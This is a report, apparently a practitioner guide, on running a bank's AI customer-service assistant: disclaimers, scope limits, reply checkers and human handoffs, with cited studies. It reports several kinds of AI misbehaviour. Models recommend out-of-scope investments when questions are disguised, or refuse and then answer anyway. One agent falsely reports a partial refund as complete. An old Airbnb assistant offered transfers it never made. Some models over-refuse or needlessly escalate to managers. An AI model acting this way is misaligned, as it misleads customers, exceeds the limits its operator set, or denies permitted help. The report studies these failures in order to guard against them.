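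Disclaimer rates also vary widely between models. In the newer audit, 21 of the 41 models added the disclaimer to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added it to 91%. An operator that leaves disclaimers to the model may therefore get one in nearly every reply or almost none, and the rate could change suddenly when the operator switches models. Models also don't necessarily add disclaimers where a mistake would be most dangerous. Across all the years Sharma and colleagues studied, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

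There are reasonable arguments for dropping these disclaimers. People may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day, and some of the voice-assistant users said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. Others complained that it made spoken answers longer and more confusing, and one dismissed it as the company protecting itself. As models improve, a warning attached to every answer will also cast doubt on correct answers more often.

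Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They argue that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice, and that people may mistake a fluent answer for one a clinician has approved. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, suggests in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies may be removing disclaimers to win users' trust and so increase usage. He also objects that companies free themselves from having to give correct advice when they leave users to judge it. That criticism applies equally to a company that keeps its warning and tells users to check everything.

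Neither side has much direct evidence. The experiments described here didn't follow people through weeks of ordinary use, so they can't show how quickly a warning loses its effect. The audits count disclaimers but don't measure what happened to the people who no longer saw them. On this evidence, a bank would probably lose little protection against overreliance by removing "AI can make mistakes" from every reply, though the line might have some value in a legal dispute. The bank could keep one general warning at the start of a conversation, for customers new to the assistant, and put its effort into specific notices.

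### Wording, place, timing and frequency

The evidence is strongest on wording, but even that comes from single experiments on other subjects. The notice should give a reason for doubt and tell the customer what to check or whom to ask. First-person wording is a reasonable default because "I'm not sure" had a clearer effect overall than "It's not clear". The bank should avoid percentages, which people interpret in incompatible ways.

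There is much less evidence on where to put the notice. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared a disclaimer in ordinary type below a text, in bold below it and in a banner above it, using phrases such as "This is general information, not financial advice." The choice made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But the study had only 52 participants, and its measure was poor, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.23 to 3.40 given by those who had seen one.

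The notice is still better placed inside the reply, next to the claim it concerns. The reminders in the logic and classroom experiments appeared there, and a customer who scrolls down to read an answer may no longer see a banner at the top of the chat.

None of these experiments compared a notice in the chat with one shown later, when the person is about to act, so the case for the later notice rests on common sense. A bank can show both, because its customers often move their money in the same app. A reminder on the transfer screen would reach a customer who acts days after reading the answer, when she can still change her mind and has a reason to pay attention.

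The evidence slightly favors using notices sparingly. The interviews suggest that people stop caring about notices they see repeatedly, and the calculation from the medical quiz shows that the harm from doubting correct answers can outweigh the benefit of a notice. A sensible rule is to show a notice only with the kinds of answers that the bank knows may be wrong for the customer. If the bank could correct the answer instead, it should do that and leave out the notice.

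### The bank's disclaimer, rewritten

The bank currently puts this line under every reply:

"AI can make mistakes. Please check important information."

A customer asks where to keep £2,000 that she'll need in six months, and the assistant suggests a fixed-term account that pays more than her current one but is locked until 5 June. The new scope label allows suggestions about savings accounts, but she can't tell from the general warning which part of this suggestion to check.

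To rewrite it, the bank first lists what could be wrong. The interest rate could be out of date, but the bank can prevent that by connecting the assistant to its current rates. She might not realise that the account is locked, so the assistant should make that clear in the answer itself. What remains is something the assistant can't know, which is whether she has bills to pay from accounts at other banks. It could ask her, and it should, but she may not remember them all during a chat. The new notice reads:

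"I can't see bills you pay from other banks. Check what's due before 5 June, because you can't take money out of this account until then. If you might need it sooner, our Easy Saver has no lock."

The disclaimer's first sentence gives the reason for doubt, the second explains what the customer should check and why, and the third offers an alternative if she finds a problem. At 38 words, the disclaimer is much longer than the old line, so the bank should attach it only to answers it concerns. It appears directly below the suggestion and again on the screen where the customer confirms the transfer.

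The audit found about 420 recommendations a week to switch to another of the bank's accounts. If a third of them are for locked accounts, customers will see the notice in about 140 conversations a week, while the old line appeared in all 10,000.

The bank can also estimate whether the notice saves customers more than it costs them. In the audit, customers acted on 10 of the 14 account recommendations that the bank followed up, so about 100 of these 140 customers would lock their money away. Suppose 10 of them have forgotten a bill and would each pay a £25 charge for missing it. The other 90 would each earn about £10 more, which is one extra percentage point on £2,000 for six months. If the notice stops 5 of the 10 and puts off 4 of the 90, it saves customers £125 and costs them £40. If it still stops 5 but puts off 13 of the 90, it costs them £130, slightly more than it saves.

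## Make the assistant's replies keep to the label

The bank's new label rules out recommendations on investments and debts, but the assistant will keep making them until the bank changes how the assistant replies. In the audit, 39 of the 500 conversations contained such a recommendation. At that rate, there are about 780 a week, and customers act on about 420 of them. The bank can reduce the number by changing its instructions to the model, sorting customers' questions with a classifier, limiting the documents the assistant draws on, and checking each reply before the customer sees it.

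### What model developers prescribe

Most operators begin with written instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts. The bank might instruct the assistant to explain accounts and charges, to never recommend an investment, and to refer customers who want a recommendation to an adviser.

Developers train their models to follow such instructions within limits. OpenAI publishes its limits in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and operators can override most of the default guidelines. A customer who types "forget your rules and tell me what to buy" should therefore get the same answer as before. The October 2025 version of the spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes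 exceptions for some categories of instruction, including those that could lead to harm.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also lets operators narrow what Claude does. But whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. The bank can have Claude decline investment questions, but an instruction to change the subject without telling users that it can't help would conflict with the constitution. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026.

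These documents describe how the models are meant to behave. An operator still has to find out how often they do.

### How well models follow the instructions

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, set up 21 assistants for particular jobs, such as helping a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments. They gave each one 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, then disguised the same questions to look like part of the job. These are the results in English for three leading models of the time.

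| Model | Answered questions within its job | Refused unrelated questions | Refused them in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Cheaper models were less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.9% of the unrelated questions, so an operator that switches to a smaller model to save money should repeat its tests.

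The high scores are only mildly reassuring for a bank, because a physics question is easy to recognise as outside its scope. "Should I move my savings into your fund?" is harder because it is about the bank's own product. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such questions for eight invented organisations. One was a financial firm whose assistant was allowed to describe the firm's products but not give investment advice. With instructions alone, seven models handled at least 97% of the plainly permitted questions correctly, but they refused only 13% (GPT-5) to 40% of the plainly forbidden ones.

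That figure probably makes GPT-5 look worse than it was. Choi and colleagues counted only refusals as correct, so a harmless reply with some general information counted as a failure. They also ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to a minimum. Even so, the gap between 98% and 13% is too wide for the bank to assume that a model that avoids physics will also avoid investment advice.

Firmer wording didn't help much. When Choi and colleagues told five of the models to refuse forbidden questions immediately, refusal rates changed by at most about two percentage points, and sometimes fell. Adding eight sample questions and replies helped Claude Sonnet 4 more, raising its refusal rate for disguised forbidden questions from 20% to 34%. But it also answered only 87% of the permitted questions that resembled forbidden ones, down from 93%.

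Customers also combine permitted and forbidden requests, as in "What does your fund charge, and should I put half my savings in it?" The right reply states the charge and leaves out the recommendation. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 questions that each involved two or more of a company's rules, and tested nine models on them. The table shows the share of wrong replies for four of the models, overall and for three of the four kinds of question.

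| Model | All questions | Answer one part, omit another | Ask for something first | Send the user elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.9% | 13.2% | 17.9% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.3% | 14.3% | 26.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 21.2% | 35.8% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.3% | 46.4% | 49.7% | 53.3% |

The average across all nine models was 33.1%. When Liu and colleagues split the questions so that each involved a single rule, the five models they retested got only 2% to 4% wrong. A bank that tests its rules one at a time could therefore conclude that the assistant is nearly perfect.

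The bank shouldn't expect a third of its own replies to be wrong, since Liu and colleagues designed the questions to expose failures. In a smaller comparison, the error rate was 4% on questions a model wrote from the rules alone, against 32% on questions from their full method. Stronger models have also come out since. But questions that involve more than one rule are common. They made up 47.6% of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots and were about three times as likely to go wrong.

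The error rate was highest, at 55%, on questions designed to draw an answer from a model before it had asked for information it needed. The new label creates this situation whenever a customer asks which savings account to use, because the assistant is supposed to find out when she'll need the money before it suggests one. A model may well suggest an account first and ask afterwards.

### Sorting the questions

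A classifier can check whether a customer's question is in scope before it reaches the assistant. Choi and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and blocked every question it labelled as forbidden. The refusal rate for plainly forbidden questions rose to about 97%, whichever model they used as the assistant, but for disguised ones it reached only 54% to 61%. The drawback was that customers with legitimate questions that sounded forbidden got a proper answer only 35% to 38% of the time.

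Suppose 800 of the bank's 10,000 weekly conversations contain a plainly out-of-scope question, and 600 contain a permitted one that sounds similar, such as "What would £5,000 in the fund cost me over five years?" The other 8,600 are routine. At the rates for GPT-5, the bank would correctly refuse about 770 of the 800 out-of-scope questions. It would also wrongly refuse about 360 of the 600 similar-sounding questions and 440 of the routine ones, since even a 5% error rate affects many customers when most questions are routine. That is roughly one permitted question refused for every out-of-scope question stopped.

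Today's small models would probably classify questions more accurately. The bank can also reduce the harm from mistakes by passing flagged questions to the assistant instead of blocking them. The assistant would get stricter instructions to give the relevant facts, make no recommendation, and say who can make one. A customer whose question was legitimate is then still told the charge she asked about.

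A classifier that checks only users' questions cannot catch a recommendation that nobody asked for. For example, a customer might ask what a fund charges, which is in scope, and the assistant might add that the fund would suit her.

### Limiting the documents

The bank can have the assistant answer only from approved documents, such as its table of rates and the funds' fact sheets. This mainly prevents factual errors, including invented products and charges, as long as someone keeps the documents current.

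Giving the assistant documents to draw on does little to keep it within its stated scope. When Choi and colleagues gave models company documents, refusals of forbidden questions improved only slightly and inconsistently. A recommendation can be out of scope even if every fact in it comes from an approved page. The recommendation may even come from the documents, if a product page describes a fund as "ideal for first-time investors". The bank should remove sales copy of that kind from what the assistant can read.

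### Checking the reply

A second model can check each draft and send back any that breaks the rules. This is the only one of the four methods that can catch an unprompted recommendation, but how well it works depends on what the checker is given. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash as the checker on 200 replies that people had already marked. It caught 26% of the wrong replies when given the company's full list of rules, and 70% when given a short list of what the particular reply had to include and avoid. With the short list, it also wrongly flagged about 5% of the good replies.

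If the assistant drafts 780 out-of-scope recommendations a week, a checker with the full rulebook would let about 580 through, and one with specific lists about 240. The checker with specific lists would also hold up around 430 good replies, assuming one reply to check per conversation, but rewriting a reply delays the customer by only a few seconds. Liu and colleagues prepared a list for each test question in advance. The bank can't do that for live questions, so it would need a list for each common type, and its results would probably be somewhat worse. For a question about whether to buy a fund, the list might require the reply to state the charge and include the adviser's booking link, and forbid it to give an amount, use the word "suits" or mention what other customers do.

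The checker should look for more than a refusal. In Choi and colleagues' tests with disguised questions, 61% to 65% of the failures by proprietary models, such as GPT-5 and Claude, were replies that refused and then gave the forbidden answer.

The checker should also review every reply in a conversation. Lei and colleagues found that once some models had answered one disguised question, they became much worse at refusing the next. Llama 3.3's refusal rate for plainly unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. They ran this test only on models with openly available weights, and the leading commercial models may do better. Still, if the checker rejects a draft, the bank should delete it from the conversation so that it doesn't make the model less likely to refuse later questions.

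### Refuse, inform or answer

All of this assumes the operator knows how the assistant should answer an out-of-scope question, and people disagree about that. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends refusing or redirecting. Its example is an assistant that helps people use a clinical research platform and gets a question about treatment. Answering could breach regulations or professional norms even if the answer is correct.

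Refusal is the easiest reply to specify and check, but it can leave the user with nothing. Anthropic found that some users can't reach or afford a professional, and a bank customer with £2,000 to invest may not think an adviser is worth the trouble. If she asks a general chatbot instead, she may get a recommendation from a system that doesn't have the fund's current fact sheet, while the bank's records would show only a successful refusal.

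The opposite view is that the assistant should answer fully and add a notice. OpenAI's principle that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" gives this some support, because an adult who knows the answer's limits can decide what to do with it. For someone with no other source of help, a good answer with a caveat may well be better than no answer.

A notice leaves the recommendation in place. In the UK trial of personal advice, most people said they had followed the advice despite the researchers' caution. A disclaimer also doesn't settle the legal question for a bank.

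A reply between the two gives the permitted information and stops there. Liu and colleagues score replies against this standard, penalizing a model equally for withholding the fund's charge and for recommending the fund. This is the most useful reply the bank can give within its label, but their error rates show that it is also the hardest to get right. It doesn't prevent out-of-scope decisions, because a customer who learns that the fund is cheap may buy it for that reason alone.

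The choice depends largely on where else the user can go and what happens if she gets no answer. The bank has advisers, and a customer's savings can usually wait a week, so its assistant can reasonably give only information. A housing charity with no lawyer available until next month has reason to explain more of the law. If someone tells a pharmacy's assistant that she has taken twice her dose, she needs the emergency number and the basic safety steps straight away, regardless of the label, rather than a refusal or a page of general information.

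### When the manner contradicts the label

An assistant can encourage a customer to act without making a recommendation. If she asks whether to move half her savings into the fund and the reply opens with "Great thinking!", she takes that as a yes before she reads what the fund charges.

Some evidence suggests that a warm manner increases agreement. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A randomly chosen group saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people who saw the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it.

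The evidence is thin, though. The warm style had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, or on agreement across all answers. It raised agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, but the effect for right answers narrowly missed significance. So warmth may make people agree more, whatever they are told. That would still matter to the bank, because an out-of-scope recommendation can influence people even if it contains no error.

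A friendly manner could also make people check more. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people read a scripted chat about coffee and heart health, written in a friendly or scientific style. One of the chat's three replies contained a factual error, but the linked sources were correct. Two-thirds of the participants clicked no links. Overall, those who read the friendly version opened the sources more often, but among people with low health literacy, those who read the scientific version did so more often. Some participants said the scientific version was hard to follow, which may have led them to open the sources.

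The two styles made no detectable difference to reliance, accuracy or trust. The clicking results could easily change in a larger study, because this one had so few people and four of them opened source pages more than 20 times each. Still, those results suggest that the bank shouldn't adopt a stiff, technical style in the hope of making every customer more careful.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. After the first day, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than the third group. Over the five days, this inclination rose in all three groups, and it rose fastest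 among people whose chatbot had the profile.

At the end of the study, participants did a separate task in which they judged suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. Personalisation made no difference to how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Participants whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the plausible ones, but the researchers hadn't planned to test this. Repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation, but the study had no group that avoided chatbots, so some of the rise could come from answering the same survey every day.

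A test with first-time users may therefore understate how readily the bank's regular customers follow the assistant. By the end of the week, participants were also more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert, so regular users may be harder to persuade to ring an adviser.

The bank also has a legal reason to keep personal details out of replies about funds, because those details can make a reply look like a personal recommendation. The assistant can be friendly when helping with a lost card, but on investments it should be plain and shouldn't praise the customer's plan.

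### One question, three replies

A customer tells the assistant that she has £20,000 in savings and won't need half of it for five years. She asks, "Should I put £2,000 into your index fund?" The assistant could refuse:

"I'm sorry, I can't help with questions about investments."

This reply keeps to the label's ban on recommendations, but it is untrue, because the label says the assistant will explain the bank's products and the fund is one of them. It also leaves out the adviser mentioned in the label. The customer can reword the question, ask another chatbot, or give up. If she rewords it as "What does the fund charge?", she may get a full answer and wonder what else she could get by asking differently.

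The assistant could also recommend the fund without appearing to:

"I can't give financial advice, but many customers with savings like yours put some of the money they won't need for five years into our index fund. It charges only 0.7% a year, and you'd still have £18,000 in cash."

The regulators would probably treat this reply as advice because it closely resembles their "people like you" example. It compares her with other customers, calls the charge low and does the sum for her as though she had already decided. It then invites her to open the transfer screen and move £2,000 that evening. A checker that looked only for a refusal would pass the reply because of its first five words. Checking the facts or searching for the word "should" might not catch the problem either, since every statement could be true and come from an approved document, and "should" doesn't appear.

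The third reply gives the facts and a next step:

"I can't recommend whether to invest or how much. The fund charges 0.7% a year, or about £14 on £2,000, and you could get back less than you put in. Whether it suits you depends partly on any debts you have and when you'll need the money. One of our advisers can go through that with you. Would you like to see the available times?"

In this reply, the assistant says what it won't do and answers the part of the question that the label covers. It invites the customer to think about her debts and book a call, without suggesting that £2,000 is the right amount. It uses the figure only because she gave it, to turn a percentage into pounds.

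She may still invest without talking to anyone. The £14 charge may sound so small that she stops worrying about the risk, and the offer of a call may seem like a formality. None of the studies compared these three replies, so the case for the third rests on its content and on the weaknesses of the other two. The third reply also works only if she can get an appointment soon. If the first free one is in three weeks, she is not much better off than if the assistant had refused her.

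## Decide when and how to hand over to a person

An offer to book an adviser helps a customer only if the customer then reaches one. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as connecting the user with a person if it transfers the chat, opens a ticket for a specialist, tells the user that someone will contact them, or links directly to a live chat with staff. A phone number, an email address or a link to a help page doesn't count. By this test, the bank hands over when its assistant books an adviser's call, but not when the assistant refers a customer with debts to MoneyHelper. A promise that someone will call also passes, so the bank should check that the call took place.

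### When a handoff is worth its cost

Staff make mistakes too, and their time costs more than a reply from the assistant. The bank should therefore hand over a question when

(assistant's chance of a harmful error − person's chance) × loss > cost of the handoff.

A harmful error is a wrong answer that the customer acts on. If 8% of the assistant's answers about disputed payments are wrong and customers act on 60% of the wrong ones, the chance of a harmful error is about 5%.

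Suppose a customer paid £300 by debit card for a sofa that never arrived, and asks whether she can still dispute the payment. If she is wrongly told that the deadline has passed, she'll drop the claim and lose £300. The assistant has a 5% chance of making this mistake, a member of staff has a 1% chance, and the handoff costs £6. Handing over saves an average of (0.05 − 0.01) × £300 = £12, twice the cost of the handoff, so the assistant should transfer her.

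Another customer asks when his branch closes on Saturday. A wrong answer would waste a bus trip, costing him about £5. With the same error rates, a handoff would save only (0.05 − 0.01) × £5, or 20p, on average, so the assistant should answer the question itself.

At these rates, a handoff pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds £150 (£6 / 0.04). The bank could send disputes above £150 to staff and leave the rest to the assistant. But losing £100 is much worse for someone with £120 in her account than for someone with £20,000, so the bank should lower the threshold for customers with little money. The £6 comes out of the bank's own budget, while the £12 is mostly the customers' money, so a bank that counted only its own costs would hand over far too rarely.

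The rule's main weakness is that the bank rarely knows the error rates this precisely. If reviewers find 5 harmful errors in 100 conversations about disputes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 2%, a handoff saves £3, which is less than the £6 it costs, but at 11% it saves £30. The error rate for staff is just as uncertain unless the bank reviews their answers in the same way. An average over all topics can also mislead, since an assistant that makes harmful errors in 1% of all conversations may make them in 5% of those about disputes. Where the possible loss is large and the error rate unknown, the bank should hand over until it has reviewed enough answers to estimate the rate more precisely.

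Some handoffs don't depend on this calculation. Under the bank's label, only an adviser may recommend a fund, however accurate the assistant is. A customer who asks for a person should also get one, since she may know something about her problem that the bank's figures don't include.

### Take over before the customer is frustrated

The best evidence on timing comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site in China. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 worked without one. The agent handled standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Supervisors took over when the agent had difficulty and handled all their other chats themselves. The comparison lasted 17 days,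 after two weeks in which neither group had the agent.

For standard requests, chats in the AI group were about 15% shorter. (Wang and colleagues give 16.8%, a difference in logarithms.) Customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise could be chance, although a similar one was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day. In the chats that supervisors handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the supervisors switched away from those customers less often.

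The researchers then sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by what, if anything, had prompted a takeover, and matched each with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish. The table shows the researchers' logarithmic figures for chat length as ordinary percentages.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
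| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

After a technical failure, customers lost some time, but the worker served them about as well as if the agent had never been involved. Frustrated customers did worse, and workers seem to have made less effort for them. Workers sent these customers an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure. A language model that graded the transcripts gave the workers lower scores for diagnosing the problem and offering solutions, but not for empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers held back because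 these chats looked beyond repair. Takeovers for frustration also tended to come later in the chat than the other two kinds.

The evidence for stepping in early is weaker than it looks in the table, because Alibaba randomised who had the agent but not when workers took over. The researchers matched chats on details such as the topic and the tone of the customer's first message, which can't account for what happened later in the chat. Every customer in the second row had become frustrated or doubtful, but many in the matched chats probably never did. So part of the gap in ratings would exist even if the takeovers had helped.

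Still, a worker who will have to take over loses little by doing it sooner. The bank should hand the customer over at the first sign that the assistant can't solve the problem, such as a request it has no power to carry out or a question the customer asks twice. If the woman with the missing sofa writes "That's not what I asked", the bank has a good reason to transfer her then, before she has explained the delivery date three times.

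Low ratings are a poorer signal that a customer needs a person. Customers served only by the assistant gave much lower ratings than those served only by people, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Some may have disliked the way the assistant wrote. A bank that transferred every customer who seemed less than fully satisfied would send staff many problems the assistant had already solved.

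### Why customers try to skip the assistant

Even a well-timed handoff puts the customer through two stages, and people dislike that. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, first asked 400 people about a recent experience with customer service. Across two rounds of the survey, chatbots had resolved 34–42% of requests and human agents had resolved 79–87%. But 77–79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of those who spoke to a person. Respondents relied on memory and may have taken different problems to chatbots than to human agents, so the gap in resolution rates doesn't measure how much better human agents are at the same task.

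In the experiments that followed, participants chose whether to wait in line for a person who would certainly resolve their request or go straight to a chatbot that might fail, in which case they would still have to wait for a person. They then had to sit through some of the waits they had chosen. If every stage lasts 20 seconds, choosing the person takes 40 seconds, including the wait. Choosing a chatbot that succeeds 75% of the time takes 30 seconds on average (20 + 0.25 × 40).

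Many participants chose the person even when the chatbot would have saved them time. In those decisions, the share choosing the chatbot was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if everyone had picked the faster option. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to start with a stage that may only pass you on to another. It appeared even when the researchers removed every mention of people and chatbots, so it isn't just a dislike of AI. Calling the first stage a chatbot reduced its use further, but only when the waits were longer.

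The researchers also tested whether being candid about its limits helps a chatbot. One version admitted when it couldn't resolve a request, while another always proposed a solution, right or wrong. When waits were short, about 40 seconds in total, participants chose the candid version more often. When waits were twice as long, candour made no detectable difference, and the effect wasn't significant across both groups combined. The abstract of the published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, reports gatekeeper aversion but doesn't mention candour. The bank therefore can't count on candour to make its assistant more popular. A better reason for candour is that a made-up answer about the sofa could cost the customer £300.

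Shortening the wait for a person after the chatbot fails might help more. Kagan and colleagues used their results to model a service in which customers the chatbot couldn't help wait 10% less than those who went straight to the queue for a person. More customers would then try the chatbot first, and the company could cut its staffing costs by up to 14.7%. This is a projection, and no company in the study tried it. But a shorter wait would be easy for the bank to arrange, and it seems fair to someone who has already spent ten minutes with the assistant.

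A long wait can also make a handoff worse for customers than an answer from the assistant, even when the assistant makes more mistakes than the staff. Suppose 5% of the customers whom the bank transfers about a £300 dispute get tired of waiting and never pursue it. They lose the full £300, while the other 95% face the staff's 1% error rate, so the average loss is 0.05 × £300 + 0.95 × £3, or £17.85. If the assistant had answered everyone, with its 5% error rate, the average loss would have been £15.

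### Too few transfers and too many

An assistant can fail to hand over a customer who needs a person, or hand over one who doesn't. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *PersonaChatBench* how the customer's behaviour can cause either mistake. They gave AI models 132 customer service cases and had another model play customers with different habits. The policy for each case specified the right decision and how the conversation should end. The results here are for 14 of the models.

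One type of customer always wanted to know the reason for the outcome. In the 41 cases where the right decision was to approve the request and close the case, the models handed 31.2% of conversations with this customer to a manager (179 of 574), compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Of those 179 transfers, 152 broke the policy. The models had usually approved the request and carried it out correctly, but when the customer then asked what had originally gone wrong, most said they couldn't see a cause and offered her a manager.

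These transfers to a manager also scored lower on a separate check of whether the assistant had met the customer's needs, although a real customer might be glad to speak to a manager. In one case that Deng and colleagues examined closely, the record showed that someone had removed the service by mistake. Three of the 20 models they tested gave that answer and closed the case, and the other 17 passed it to a manager.

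If the bank's assistant behaved like this in 1,000 conversations with such customers, it would transfer 312 of them instead of 38. The extra 274 transfers would cost £1,644 at £6 each and take about 46 hours of staff time at ten minutes each, and the customers who did need a person would wait longer. When a customer asks why the bank charged the fee it has just refunded, the assistant should tell her what the record shows. If it shows no reason, the assistant should say so and ask whether she wants someone to look into it.

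The models also handed over too few cases when the customer gave up early. In 34 cases, the policy required the model to refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. This type of customer said "never mind" as soon as she heard the refusal. The models completed 47.7% of these cases correctly, down from 71.6% with a neutral customer. They were about as likely to make the right decision with either customer, but this one left before they had arranged the callback.

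The bank can reduce that risk by putting the refusal and the offer in one message: "I can't waive this fee, but a colleague can review it. Shall I ask them to call you on the number we have?"

Deng and colleagues simulated their customers, so the percentages may not carry over to real ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, report a live test at Airbnb. In Airbnb's old support assistant, the same model chose what to do and wrote the reply, so it could tell a user that an agent would help without having decided to transfer them. In the new system, one model decides whether to transfer the user, and a second writes the reply and can't add its own offer of a transfer.

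In early 2026, Airbnb randomly gave 1,346 users the new system and kept 1,328 on the old one. Replies that offered to connect the user with a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49% of all replies, and replies that transferred a user who had asked for a person fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate at which users actually reached staff hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The old assistant apparently offered many transfers that never took place.

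Airbnb had also changed the models' instructions and training, so separating the two roles may not explain the whole drop. A steady total also doesn't prove that the right people reached a person. Suppose 50 of 500 conversations at the bank call for a person. The assistant might transfer 40 of those and 30 of the others, or 20 of those and 50 of the others. The transfer rate is 14% in both cases, but 10 customers who needed a person didn't get one in the first case, and 30 didn't in the second. *SCOPE* avoids this problem by asking separately whether the whole conversation warranted a transfer and whether the last reply made one.

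Airbnb has other protections against missed handovers. Separate detectors send safety-related messages to staff whatever the main model decides, and users can ask for a person at any point. Staff also review flagged conversations afterwards and contact the users. The bank could use the same approach for signs of fraud, where a missed handover could cost a customer far more than £300.

### What the handoff must carry

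A well-timed transfer can still fail if the customer has to start again. In an example transcript from Taobao, a customer who had paid 653 for a product was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. The worker who took over first had to ask whether she had the right order number. She then found that the refund had left out a service fee, and she returned the rest. She caught the agent's mistake only because she checked the order again instead of treating the case as closed.

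The bank should give the member of staff the customer's question, what the assistant has already told her, and anything she has done as a result. The assistant may not know which of its answers was wrong, so the note should give its exact words on any date, amount or recommendation. A summary such as "Explained dispute rules" would hide the mistake. For the customer with the missing sofa, the note might read:

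"She wants to dispute the £300 she paid on 2 January for a sofa that was due on 20 February but never arrived. The assistant told her, 'You're too late to dispute this payment.' Nobody has checked that answer. She hasn't contacted the shop since. The app has confirmed her identity."

The person who reads this can see that the assistant may have counted the deadline from the payment date instead of the delivery date. He should explicitly correct the answer the customer was given, even if he can open the dispute without mentioning the error. Otherwise she may repeat the false deadline to a friend or use it herself next time. He should also ask whether she has already acted on the answer. A customer who moved £5,000 on the assistant's recommendation may need help reversing the transfer, and he won't find that out if he answers only her latest question.

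The note should also include the reason for the transfer. Airbnb's developers found that when one AI model passed another only the sources for a reply, the second model didn't know, for example, why an action was unavailable. A member of staff without that information could easily promise something the bank had already ruled out.

### Outside opening hours

If nobody is available, the assistant should say so before the customer agrees to a transfer. It can then tell her when staff will be back, offer a specific time for a call, and attach the conversation to the request. "Someone will be in touch" is too vague for her to judge whether to wait or look for help elsewhere.

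What she should do in the meantime depends on how much harm a delay would do. A question about investing can usually wait until Monday, and the assistant should say so. A customer whose card is missing needs to freeze it in the app straight away, and the bank needs people on its fraud line all night.

The hardest cases involve a deadline. Suppose the customer with the missing sofa writes at eight in the evening and her right to dispute the payment ends at midnight. If she waits until morning, she loses £300. The assistant should register the dispute immediately and leave the decision to staff. If the bank hasn't given it the power to do that, it should answer her itself rather than arrange a callback for the next day, because a 5% chance of a harmful error would cost her only £15 on average. The usual decision rule assumes that staff can help in time, so the bank needs a different instruction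 for the night.

### Legal rights to reach a person

In some places, customers have a right to reach a person, even if the operator doesn't think a handoff is worthwhile. Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), covers larger companies and providers of basic services, such as water and energy, of any size. According to its preamble, companies may use AI, but customers who want personal attention must be able to get it from trained staff. According to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), automated answers can't be the only service. When customers ask for a person, companies must connect them to one by phone within three minutes in at least 95% of cases. Customers can ask for a supervisor if the first person doesn't satisfy them.

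The law took effect on 28 December 2025, but KPMG (2026) says companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt their services. Monlex (2026), a law firm, advises them to let customers move from a chatbot to a person at any point in a conversation, including the start.

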